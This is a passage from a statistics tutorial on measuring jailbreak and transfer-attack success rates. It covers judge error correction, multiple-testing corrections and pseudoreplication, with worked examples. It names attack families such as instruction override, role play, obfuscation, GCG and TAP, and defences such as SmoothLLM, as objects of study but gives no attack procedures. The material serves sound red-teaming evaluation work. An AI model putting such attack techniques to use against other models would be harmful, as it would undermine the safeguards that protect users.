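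These figures probably understate how well judges perform in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals. The differences between models are still a reason for caution, and the study included no defended variants. It notes that one well-known defence trains models to produce meaningless text in response to harmful requests, which may confuse judges further. A judge that works well on the original model may therefore work badly on the defended one.

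*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared two judges with human labels on five models. Agreement between its GPT judge and the human labels was especially low for the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. Two newer judges also gave ASRs that differed by about 30% for each of these models.

### When a shared protocol preserves the ranking

A common-sense reply is that absolute ASRs don't matter much for ranking variants. If every variant faces the same prompts, number of tries and judge, any errors should affect all of them alike.

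This is correct if the judge's error rates really are the same for every variant. The formula then gives

observed gap = (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true gap.

The gap shrinks but keeps its direction, provided the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) found similar stability when language models graded answers to maths problems. One judge was too lenient and another too strict, but both ranked the models in the same order.

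If the judge's error rates differ between A and B, the ranking can be wrong. With the judge in the example above, A's true success rate could be 20% and B's 10%, but A would still look slightly more robust because the measured rates would be 22.0% for A and 22.5% for B.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal on real data when two judges graded two models' reasoning on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. One judge recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The task was grading answers, but the same arithmetic applies to detecting attacks.

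Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar disagreement from a study of jailbreaks. A rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the ranking. Either judge could have served as the fixed protocol, but if both were meant to apply the same criteria, at least one ranking must be wrong.

Large differences are harder to explain away, but they also depend on how a study summarises its results. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, count a jailbreak as universal if its ASR exceeds 75% in at least one of five areas of risk. In 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, they found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a cut-off can magnify judge error. With no false positives, a judge with 95% sensitivity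 would count a jailbreak as universal once its true ASR passed 79%, but a judge with 80% sensitivity would do so only above 94%. Timm and colleagues report their judge's error rates separately for each model, so readers can check whether judge error affects the ranking.

Success rates are not comparable if one variant's training data included the test prompts, even with a fixed protocol and a perfect judge. That variant may refuse those prompts and still comply with similar ones.

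### Correcting the rates

The first remedy is to use one threat model and one judge for every cell of the matrix. The second is to have people label a random sample of responses from every variant, without knowing which variant produced them. The labels give the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each variant, and rearranging the earlier formula then corrects the ASR:

estimated true rate = (observed ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

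For A this is (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 10%, and for B it is (22.5 − 15)/(90 − 15) = 10%, so the false gap disappears.

The labels have to come from both variants. If the analyst used the average false-positive rate of 10% for both, the corrected rates would be 4.4% and 15.6%, and the gap would grow from 9 points to 11. Fiedler saw the same effect in the biology data, where applying Qwen's error rates to both models moved one judge's estimate of Gemma's deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0.

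The labelled sample adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of a corrected rate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²,

where p is the observed ASR from n responses, θ is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. People labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses. The division by (s − f)² means that a poor judge makes the result much less certain.

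Suppose the judge grades 520 responses from each variant and people label another 200 from each, about 180 harmless and 20 harmful. The results below are for the gap between B and A, assuming that all the samples are independent and match the true rates exactly.

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw ASRs | 9.0 points | 4.4 to 13.6 |
| Judge's ASRs, corrected with the formula | 0 | −9.5 to 9.5 |
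| Human labels only | 0 | −5.9 to 5.9 |
| Human labels, adjusted with the judge's scores | 0 | −4.9 to 4.9 |

The corrected estimate is less precise here than one that ignores the judge. The last row uses PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled average and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average scores on the two sets of responses. It gives the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. In Fiedler's biology data, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, although it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

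The labelled responses may not be a random sample, for example because the analyst included extra harmful ones. Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula remains unbiased in that case if the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled sets, whereas methods like PPI++ can become biased.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the observed ASR by multiplying it by the share of flagged responses that people confirm as harmful. This takes less labeling because people only label flagged responses. In the example, it gives 9% for both variants, which removes the false gap but leaves out harmful responses that the judge did not flag. If the judge misses more harmful responses for one variant than for the other, the comparison is still biased.

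*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that Chouldechova and colleagues diagnose the problem only qualitatively and do not say where more data would solve it. For judge error, the variance formula shows that even with unlimited judged prompts, the same 200 labels per variant would leave an interval of about 7.5 points either side of the corrected gap, so the money is better spent on more labels.

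Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) for each model, with intervals. If these rates differ clearly between two variants, he advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

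## Seven language models and 21 pairwise tests: controlling false discoveries

A study that compares many models runs many tests, and some will show a difference by chance even if the judge makes no mistakes. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) gave the same 250 jailbreak prompts to seven language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts came in equal numbers from five attack families: direct requests, role play, hypothetical framing, commands to override the model's instructions, and obfuscated text. None of the seven models served as a source, so the common-source rule holds for every pair.

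| Model | Successful attacks out of 250 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 155 | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 | 29.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65 | 26.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 50 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 18.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43 | 17.2% |

Niloy and Rahaman compared every pair of models with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the outcomes from both samples together and checks whether one sample tends to rank higher. For yes-or-no outcomes, it gives almost the same result as the two-proportion test. Of the 21 tests, 14 had p-values below 0.05. They did not correct for the number of tests because they considered the study exploratory.

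If all seven models were equally robust, about one of the 21 tests would have a p-value below 0.05 on average (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). Fourteen is far more than that, so at least some of the differences are almost certainly real, though the count doesn't show which ones.

### Two ways to measure error

A family of tests is the set of hypotheses that the analyst corrects together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. For 21 independent tests at the 0.05 level with no real differences, it would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. For the 21 pairwise tests among seven equally sized groups, it is about 44%, because tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together. The average number of false positives is 1.05 in both cases.

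The false discovery proportion is the share of false positives among the results declared significant. If an analyst rejects R null hypotheses and V of them are true, this proportion is V/R, or zero if R is zero. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of this proportion over many repetitions of the study.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) points out that if every null hypothesis is true, any rejection is a false discovery, so the proportion of false discoveries among the rejections is 1. The FDR then equals the family-wise error rate. When some differences are real, the FDR is usually lower, so a method that limits only the FDR can declare more results significant.

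### Four corrections

Let m be the number of tests and p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍ₘ₎ their sorted p-values. Each method below gives adjusted p-values, which the analyst compares directly with 0.05.

The **Bonferroni** correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, m, up to a maximum of 1. With 21 tests, an unadjusted p-value must be at most 0.05/21 ≈ 0.0024 to be significant at the 5% level. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, at or below 5%, because that chance is at most the sum of the chances for each test.

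**Holm** multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on down to 1. If an adjusted value comes out lower than the one before it, the analyst raises it to match:

Holm₍ᵢ₎ = the largest value of (m − r + 1) × p₍ᵣ₎ for r from 1 to i, capped at 1.

Holm's method also limits the family-wise error rate to 5%. Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. When the method first rejects one of these, it has rejected at most m − m₀ others, so the cut-off is still no higher than 0.05/m₀. The chance that any of the m₀ true hypotheses has a p-value that low is at most m₀ × 0.05/m₀, or 5%. This holds even if the tests are not independent, so Holm is always at least as good as Bonferroni.

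**Benjamini-Hochberg** limits the FDR. It divides m × p₍ᵢ₎ by the rank i and, working back from the largest p-value, lowers any adjusted value that exceeds the one after it:

BH₍ᵢ₎ = the smallest value of m × p₍ᵣ₎ / r for r from i to m.

With a cut-off of p₍ᵣ₎, an analyst makes r rejections and should expect at most m × p₍ᵣ₎ false positives. The ratio m × p₍ᵣ₎ / r is therefore a cautious estimate of the share of rejections that are false.

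**Benjamini-Yekutieli** multiplies the Benjamini-Hochberg values by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is 3.65 for 21 tests, and again caps the results at 1. With this correction, the FDR limit holds no matter how the tests depend on each other.

Niloy and Rahaman published only a few of their p-values, but their success counts are enough to recalculate all 21. The table shows the 14 that were below 0.05.

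| Pair | Unadjusted p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral and each other model (six tests) | <0.000001 | <0.000001 | <0.000001 | <0.000001 | <0.000001 |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 3 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1 | 0.0013 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 | 0.0015 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
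| Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 | 0.0046 | 0.097 | 0.055 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.2 and Phi-4 | 0.0056 | 0.117 | 0.061 | 0.011 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 2 and Llama 3 | 0.0169 | 0.355 | 0.169 | 0.028 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 | 0.0170 | 0.358 | 0.169 | 0.028 | 0.100 |
| Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | 0.0411 | 0.863 | 0.329 | 0.062 | 0.225 |

Nine differences remain significant under both Bonferroni and Holm, 11 under Benjamini-Yekutieli and 13 under Benjamini-Hochberg. Of the differences that were significant before correction, Benjamini-Hochberg drops only the one between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, because its p-value, the fourteenth smallest, is above the threshold of 14 × 0.05/21 = 0.0333.

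The Tukey-Kramer procedure is designed for comparing all pairs of groups. It limits the family-wise error rate by using the distribution of the gap between the highest and lowest group averages. For seven groups of this size, it amounts to a cut-off of about 0.0032 for unadjusted p-values, slightly less strict than Bonferroni's 0.0024, and it would keep the same nine comparisons.

### The test behind the p-values

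Every model received the same prompts, which the Mann-Whitney test does not account for but a paired test such as McNemar's would. The overlap between successes isn't published, but the success counts for each attack family give some idea of how pairing would affect the results.

Obfuscated text succeeded 28 times out of 50 against Gemma 2 and 30 times against Llama 3.1, while direct requests never worked against either. The models therefore tend to fail on the same kinds of prompt. If an attack family's 50 prompts succeed *a* times against one model and *b* times against the other, and the outcomes are independent within the family, about *a* + *b* − 2*ab*/50 prompts will be discordant, meaning they succeed against only one of the two models. For Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the total over the five families is 62 prompts. McNemar's statistic is then 19²/62 = 5.8, and p falls from 0.041 to 0.016.

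The same calculation for all 21 pairs would leave 13 significant differences under Holm and all 14 under Benjamini-Hochberg. Switching to a paired test could therefore matter as much as the choice of correction. These figures depend on the assumption about overlap, which can be checked only with the outcome of each prompt.

A faulty judge can distort the results more than either choice. Niloy and Rahaman also scored the responses with a rule-based judge that looked for standard refusal phrases. It counted 42 successful attacks against Llama 3 and 102 against Llama 3.1, a gap that would remain significant under any of the four corrections. But the rules recognised only straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of the 102 were refusals that Llama 3.1 had written with curly ones. Removing those leaves 53 against 42, with a p-value of 0.21. Under the main judge, the gap is three prompts. The main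 judge may also be unreliable, because it is Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, and Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked it against human labels.

### The 19 tests of deepfake detectors

Mamede and colleagues applied Holm's method to all 19 tests in their study of 60 deepfake detectors, and 12 remained significant. They published the adjusted p-values, so dividing each by its Holm multiplier recovers the unadjusted one. The thirteenth adjusted p-value is 0.2769 and its multiplier is 19 − 13 + 1 = 7, which gives an unadjusted p = 0.040. The table shows the results on either side of the significance cutoff.

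| Rank | Contrast | Unadjusted p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Shared architecture family, AutoAttack | 0.0003 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 13 | Transformers or convolutional networks as sources, AutoAttack | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.058 | 0.21 |
| 14 | Shared architecture family, difference between attacks | 0.075 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
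| 15 | Face-recognition or ImageNet detectors as sources, CW-EOT | 0.105 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

All four correction methods keep the same 12 results because there is a wide gap between the twelfth and thirteenth smallest p-values.

The thirteenth result shows why readers should check whether confidence intervals are adjusted for multiple tests. Transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was 2.30 points lower than in the opposite direction, with a 95% interval from −4.48 to −0.11. The interval excludes zero, but Mamede and colleagues did not adjust their intervals, and the difference is not significant after any of the corrections.

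### What the FDR guarantee requires

If the tests are independent, the Benjamini-Hochberg method keeps the FDR at or below the chosen level multiplied by the share of null hypotheses that are true, so the method is cautious when many differences are real. The same limit holds under a form of positive dependence called PRDS (positive regression dependence on a subset). Roughly, PRDS requires that a higher p-value for a true null hypothesis never makes high p-values in other tests less likely.

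PRDS is a demanding condition. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) notes that it holds for one-sided tests on normally distributed statistics if no correlation is negative. It fails for two-sided tests if there is any correlation, because a two-sided test counts large gaps in either direction and so mixes results that raise a related test's statistic with results that lower it.

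Pairwise comparisons that share a model are correlated. Let A, B and C be the measured ASRs of three models, each with an independent sampling error of variance σ². The differences A − B and A − C both contain A's error, so their covariance is σ². Each difference has a variance of 2σ², so their correlation is ½. For A − B and B − C, B's error enters with opposite signs, so the correlation is −½. The same values hold when the models share prompts, provided the errors of every pair of models are equally correlated. Among seven models, each of the 21 tests shares a model with ten others.

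The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure is the fallback proven to control the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests. *Conditional calibration* describes such methods as usually much more conservative than Benjamini-Hochberg. In the seven-model evaluation, switching to Benjamini-Yekutieli eliminated two of the 13 significant differences.

### What is known about pairwise comparisons

Williams, Jones and Tukey ran extensive simulations of pairwise comparisons in 1999 and concluded that Benjamini-Hochberg was the best available choice. They had no proof, and Benjamini and Yekutieli still listed the question as open in 2001.

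Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False Discovery Control for Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a version for large samples. Their error rate is directional: it counts a mistake if the analyst declares a difference where there is none, or gets the sign of a real difference wrong. This suits comparisons of robustness, where naming the wrong variant as the better one is the mistake that matters most. As both the number of groups and the sample sizes grow, the directional FDR is at most

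(α/2) × (1 + q₀/q),

where α is the chosen level, q is the number of pairs and q₀ is the number of pairs with no difference. At the 5% level, the limit is 5% if no pair differs and 2.5% if every pair does. If a third of the pairs were equal, it would be 3.3%.

The proof requires groups of roughly similar size and variance, and at least one pair with a very large difference. It also requires independent groups, but models tested on the same prompts are not independent. The result concerns a growing number of groups, and seven models are few. The theorem is therefore reassuring for the evaluation above but does not strictly apply to it.

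Benjamini-Hochberg does not always limit the FDR for two-sided tests on correlated, normally distributed statistics. Many statisticians had believed that it did, whatever the correlations, and that guarantee would have covered pairwise tests, at least where the normal approximation is good. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample in which 96% of the null hypotheses are true and a single hidden factor affects every test. Certain values of this factor increase the number of real discoveries, which loosens the cut-off, and also make extreme results more common among the true null hypotheses. At a nominal level of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04% once there are enough tests. GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof in about 90 minutes, and Dobriban checked it.

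An excess that small hardly matters, but larger ones are possible. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (Lei, 2026) showed that at a nominal 5%, the worst-case FDR is at least 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided tests. Its examples use correlations chosen to inflate the FDR, and they do not show that pairwise comparisons inflate it this much.

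Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, show that for tests arranged in a sequence, the FDR cannot keep growing with the number of tests if the correlation between two tests falls quickly enough with the distance between them. Pairwise comparisons lack this structure because each comparison shares a model with more and more others as the number of models rises.

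Support for using Benjamini-Hochberg in pairwise comparisons of a few models on shared prompts therefore comes from simulations and a theorem about a related case. An analyst who needs a proven limit on the false discovery rate can use Holm or Benjamini-Yekutieli. Both still require valid individual p-values, so neither corrects for using the wrong unit of replication.

### Choosing the family

The family should contain every test that could have supported the claim the analyst wants to make. An analyst who only wants to know whether each of the six defended variants beats the undefended original needs six tests, with a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0083. Ranking all seven models requires 21 tests, with a cut-off of 0.0024. The smaller family is legitimate only if the analyst chose the narrower question before seeing the results.

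Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, transferred two kinds of attack from Llama 2 to three other models. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to a prompt, and TAP uses language models to draft and refine the prompt. The reported success rates for GCG correspond to 34 of 200 prompts against GPT-4, 31 against GPT-3.5 and 15 against Phi-2. They did not test these differences, but the two-proportion test gives p = 0.004 for GPT-4 against Phi-2 and p = 0.012 for GPT-3.5 against Phi-2.

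If the three GCG comparisons form the family, the Holm-adjusted p-values are 0.011 and 0.024, and both differences are significant. If the family also includes the three TAP comparisons, where the models hardly differed, the p-values rise to 0.023 and 0.061, and GPT-3.5 no longer differs significantly from Phi-2. An analyst can defend either family if they chose it in advance.

Adding tests with very small p-values to the family makes the Benjamini-Hochberg correction more lenient for the other tests. In the deepfake study, the contrast with an unadjusted p-value of 0.040 belongs to a group of six tests about the direction of transfer. Its Benjamini-Hochberg adjusted p-value is 0.24 when corrected within that group, but 0.058 when corrected with all 19 tests, because the larger family includes 12 very strong results.

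Researchers could abuse this by adding comparisons that are sure to be significant. Suppose Niloy and Rahaman had added three extremely weak models to their evaluation, each clearly different from the rest and from each other. There would be 45 pairs instead of 21, and all 24 new pairs would be discoveries. The cut-off for the gap between Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 would rise from 0.0333 to 38 × 0.05/45 = 0.0422, so its p-value of 0.0411 would become significant without any new data on either model.

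Under Holm's correction, very strong results take the largest multipliers and leave the others unchanged, so the adjusted p-values for the 15 pairs without Mistral would be the same if Mistral had not been included.

### Gaps noticed after seeing the matrix

A large matrix always contains some striking gaps. For 60 detectors, there are 1,770 pairs of targets and 58 common sources for each pair, which makes 102,660 possible comparisons between two cells in the same row. If there were no real differences, about 5,100 comparisons would have p-values below 0.05. An analyst who scans the matrix, picks out one gap and tests it has in effect searched all of them, even if only one test appears in the paper. A Bonferroni correction for the whole search would require a z of about 5. Mamede and colleagues avoided this problem by basing their conclusions on averages over many cells, with the contrasts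 specified in advance.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) provides a smaller example. They tested defences that screen or rewrite prompts before a language model sees them, using 100 jailbreak prompts on each of six models. They tested five of the defences on single prompts, giving 30 combinations of model and defence. In 11 of these, the ASR was higher than with no defence. The largest rise was for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, a defence that makes small random changes to the prompt. Successful attacks rose from 24 to 38, and Pratap and colleagues attribute the rise to the defence.

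An unpaired test of that rise gives p = 0.03, but it was the largest rise among 30 combinations of model and defence. Multiplying the p-value by 30 to correct for this gives 0.97. Four of the six models had an ASR of zero with no defence, so their rates could not fall, and they account for seven of the 11 rises. On the other two models, the ASR rose in four combinations and fell in six. Even among those ten combinations alone, there would be a 28% chance of at least one p-value this low with no real effects, assuming the combinations were independent. The largest fall, from 56% to 28% against Granite 4.1 with another defence, is much more convincing because it is still significant after its p-value is multiplied by 30.

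Pratap and colleagues predicted, before looking at the data, that SmoothLLM would not lower the ASR. Having made that prediction in advance supports their general argument, but the prediction was not specific to Phi-4.

When an analyst picks out the largest observed gaps, those gaps also tend to be exaggerated, because chance helped make them large. The best remedy is to retest the chosen comparison on new prompts or new sources. If the prompt set is large enough, the analyst can get a similar result by searching for gaps in one half and testing them on the other.

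### When Holm suits better than FDR control

Holm is the safer choice when each result will support a separate decision, such as which of two variants to deploy. It limits the chance of at least one false positive across all 21 tests to 5%, so the limit still applies when a reader picks out any one significant result.

An FDR limit applies only to the whole list of discoveries. Benjamini-Hochberg kept 13 differences among the seven language models, and the six that involve Mistral are beyond doubt. If 5% of the 13 were false on average, the expected 0.65 false discoveries would all be among the other seven differences, or about 9% of that group. A reader who quotes only the surprising differences is therefore relying on the less reliable part of the list.

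FDR control makes more sense than Holm for screening hundreds of source-target pairs, where Holm may miss most real differences. A few false positives do little harm if the analyst will retest the promising results. Holm is a reasonable choice for a handful of planned comparisons because it loses little power there and its meaning is easier to explain.

### Current practice

Published studies vary in how they handle multiple tests. Mamede and colleagues used the Holm correction, while Niloy and Rahaman used none. Pratap and colleagues also made no correction across their 30 combinations, and they used unpaired tests even though the prompts were shared.

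Downey-Webb and colleagues compared six categories of harm in two stages. They first ran a Friedman test, which ranks the categories within each block of related results and checks whether any category tends to rank higher. The statistic was 30.64 (p < 0.001). They then compared pairs of categories using Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which rank the paired differences, with a Bonferroni correction. Six categories form 15 pairs, so correcting for all of them gives a cut-off of 0.0033 for each test.

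Their unit of replication is less clear than their Bonferroni correction. With six categories, the Friedman statistic cannot exceed five times the number of blocks, so using the four models as blocks could give at most 20. The blocks were therefore probably combinations of model and attack, and combinations that share a model are not independent. Bonferroni does not correct for this dependence between observations within a test, although it remains valid when the tests themselves are dependent.

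We found no published use of Benjamini-Hochberg on adversarial transfer results, though one may well exist. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, used it to study how automatic edits to prompts affect language models' accuracy. They ran 60 tests covering different features of the edits and different types of task. Eleven tests had unadjusted p-values below 0.05, when three would be expected by chance, and only two remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. They treat those two as confirmed and present the other nine as ideas for later studies to test.

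## A full comparison worked with numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An analyst has a baseline model and three defended variants, A, B and C, and wants to know which resist transferred attacks better than the baseline. The analyst builds two attacks on each of six source models and tries them on all four targets. None of the sources is also a target, so every comparison follows the common-source rule. The analyst uses 1,000 test images that all four targets classified correctly before the attack, so every ASR has the same denominator.

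The baseline's ASR averages 30% under each attack. The table gives the baseline's ASR minus the variant's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the variant did better.

| Attack | Variant | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Source 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 12 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| 1 | B | 6 | 1 | 9 | 3 | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | C | 3 | −2 | 5 | 0 | −4 | 4 | 1 |
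| 2 | A | 7 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | B | 8 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | C | 4 | −1 | 5 | 1 | −2 | 5 | 2 |

All six means are positive. Before running the attacks, the analyst planned six two-sided tests, one for each variant under each attack.

### A paired t-test by source

The paired t-test measures how large the mean difference is compared with how much the differences vary between sources. Subtracting one target's ASR from the other's for each source removes any effect the source has equally on both targets.

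For B under attack 1, the differences are 6, 1, 9, 3, −1 and 6, with a mean of 4. Their distances from the mean are 2, −3, 5, −1, −5 and 2, and the squares of these add up to 68. The standard deviation, the standard error and the test statistic are then

s = √(68/5) = 3.69,

SE = 3.69/√6 = 1.51,

t = 4/1.51 = 2.66.

With six values, the statistic follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom if the true mean difference is zero and the differences are normally distributed. Its absolute value must exceed 2.57 to be significant at the 5% level, so B's result is narrowly significant, with p = 0.045. The 95% confidence interval is 4 ± 2.57 × 1.51, or 0.1 to 7.9 points.

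Mamede and colleagues needed a jackknife because each of their detectors was both a source and a target. Here, leaving out a source removes only one difference, so the jackknife would give the same standard error of 1.51.

| Attack | Variant | Mean | SD | SE | t | p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 11 | 2.37 | 0.97 | 11.39 | 0.00009 | 8.5 to 13.5 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 3.69 | 1.51 | 2.66 | 0.045 | 0.1 to 7.9 |
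| 1 | C | 1 | 3.58 | 1.46 | 0.68 | 0.52 | −2.8 to 4.8 |
| 2 | A | 6 | 2.37 | 0.97 | 6.21 | 0.0016 | 3.5 to 8.5 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 3.58 | 1.46 | 3.42 | 0.019 | 1.2 to 8.8 |
| 2 | C | 2 | 3.10 | 1.26 | 1.58 | 0.17 | −1.3 to 5.3 |

### Correcting the six tests

Without correction, four of the six differences are significant. The table sorts the tests by p-value and applies the corrections described earlier.

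| Comparison | Unadjusted p | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attack 1 | 0.00009 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| A, attack 2 | 0.0016 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| B, attack 2 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.038 | 0.092 |
| B, attack 1 | 0.045 | 0.14 | 0.068 | 0.17 |
| C, attack 2 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| C, attack 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1 |

At the 5% level, three differences are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg and two under Holm, which excludes B under attack 2. The six tests are not independent because they share a baseline and a set of sources. Benjamini-Yekutieli, which allows for any dependence, also excludes B under attack 2.

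### What the analyst may claim

Variant A is more robust than the baseline under both attacks, by about 11 points under attack 1 and 6 under attack 2. Both differences remain significant after every correction. The claim is limited to these two attacks at the budget used, with source models similar to these six.

The claim about variant B depends on which correction the analyst chose in advance. With Benjamini-Hochberg, B's gain under attack 2 counts as a discovery, though the list of discoveries may include some false ones. With Holm, it is only a promising result to retest. Neither correction supports a claim about B under attack 1.

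There is no good evidence that variant C is more robust than the baseline, but this doesn't show that the two are equal. The intervals still allow a gain of about 5 points under either attack. To claim that any effect is small, the analyst needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a margin set in advance. At the 5% level, they do if the 90% interval lies inside the margin. C's 90% intervals run from −1.9 to 3.9 points under attack 1 and from −0.5 to 4.5 under attack 2, so the analyst could call C equivalent to the baseline with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about attacks on search-based language models, with equivalence tests that could rule out large effects but not necessarily small ones.

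Comparing A with B requires a separate test on A's row minus B's. Under attack 1, A's lead over B is 6, 8, 5, 7, 9 and 7 points, with a mean of 7 and a p-value of 0.00007. This difference would remain significant after a Holm correction even in a family of 12 tests that included every pair of variants. Under attack 2, the mean lead is 1 point, with a p-value of 0.20.

The lead under attack 1 varies much less between sources (SD 1.4) than B's gain over the baseline (SD 3.7). A's and B's gains rise and fall together, probably because attacks from some sources transfer unusually well to the baseline.

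### Treating 6,000 trials as independent

Each target faced 1,000 images from each of six sources, or 6,000 attacked images per attack. An analyst might pool these and use the two-proportion test. For B under attack 1, the rates are 30% and 26%, so the common rate is 28% and

z = 0.04 / √(0.28 × 0.72 × 2/6,000) = 0.04/0.0082 = 4.9.

The p-value falls from 0.045 to about 0.000001. For C under attack 2, the difference between 30% and 28% gives z = 2.4 and p = 0.016. Pooling makes five of the six differences significant, and all five remain significant after the Holm correction.

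The pooled test ignores the variation between sources, so its standard error for B is 0.82 points, compared with 1.51 when calculated from the six differences. By that measure, the 6,000 trials hold about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this error pseudoreplication, which means counting observations as independent when they are not. In one of the tutorial's examples, a million packets from a single run of a network simulation are one experimental unit observed a million times. The tutorial recommends that students reduce each independent run to one number before calculating any statistics. The source-level t-test does this by reducing each source's 1,000 images to one difference.

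The loss of information can be much larger than in the example. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) analysed 400 runs, made up of 50 random seeds on each of eight tasks. About two thirds of the variation was between tasks (an intraclass correlation of 0.675). The design effect, the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance, was

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.675 = 34.1,

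so the 400 runs were worth 400/34.1 = 11.7 independent ones.

Pooling can also make noise look like a real effect. In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) tested scoring rules that decide which version of a classifier to keep during training. In the ten-class tests, average performance rose with the size of a penalty in the rule, but the rise was not distinguishable from noise once the analysis accounted for the nesting of runs within seeds and selection modes.

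Treating each combination of source and attack as a separate observation is a milder version of the same error. Six sources and two attacks give 12 differences for B, with a mean of 4.5 points, and a t-test on all 12 gives p = 0.001. But the 12 differences aren't independent, because a source that favours B under one attack tends to favour it under the other. Averaging the two differences for each source first leaves six values, and a t-test on those gives p = 0.028.

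*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) made this error in a study of detectors for fraudulent text messages. It treated each combination of model and attack as an independent observation, with nine for classical models and six for transformers. A one-sided Mann-Whitney test gave p = 0.0024 for greater degradation in the classical models. The study used three attacks, so these 15 observations came from three classical models and two transformers. If each model counted as one observation, even perfect separation between the two groups would give p = 0.10.

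### Fixed and random sources

The right standard error depends on the claim, so analysing the 6,000 trials can be correct. If the claim concerns only these six sources, they are fixed, and a repeat of the study would use the same six with new images. If the claim extends to other sources, the six are a sample ("random" in statistical terms), and the differences between them add to the uncertainty.

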